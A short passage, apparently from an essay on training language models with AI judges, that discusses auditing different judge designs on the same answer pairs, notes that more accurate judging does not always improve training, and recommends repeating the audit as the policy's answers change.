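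A developer can run the same pairs through a rubric, a fact list and an unlabelled reference, which would give some evidence about designs that haven't been tested in training. One search found no published audit of this kind. A design that passes the audit wouldn't be guaranteed to produce a better policy, since Zhang and colleagues found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that more accurate judging doesn't always improve training. The policy will also learn to write answers that weren't in the audit, so the developer should repeat the audit during training with the policy's newest answers.
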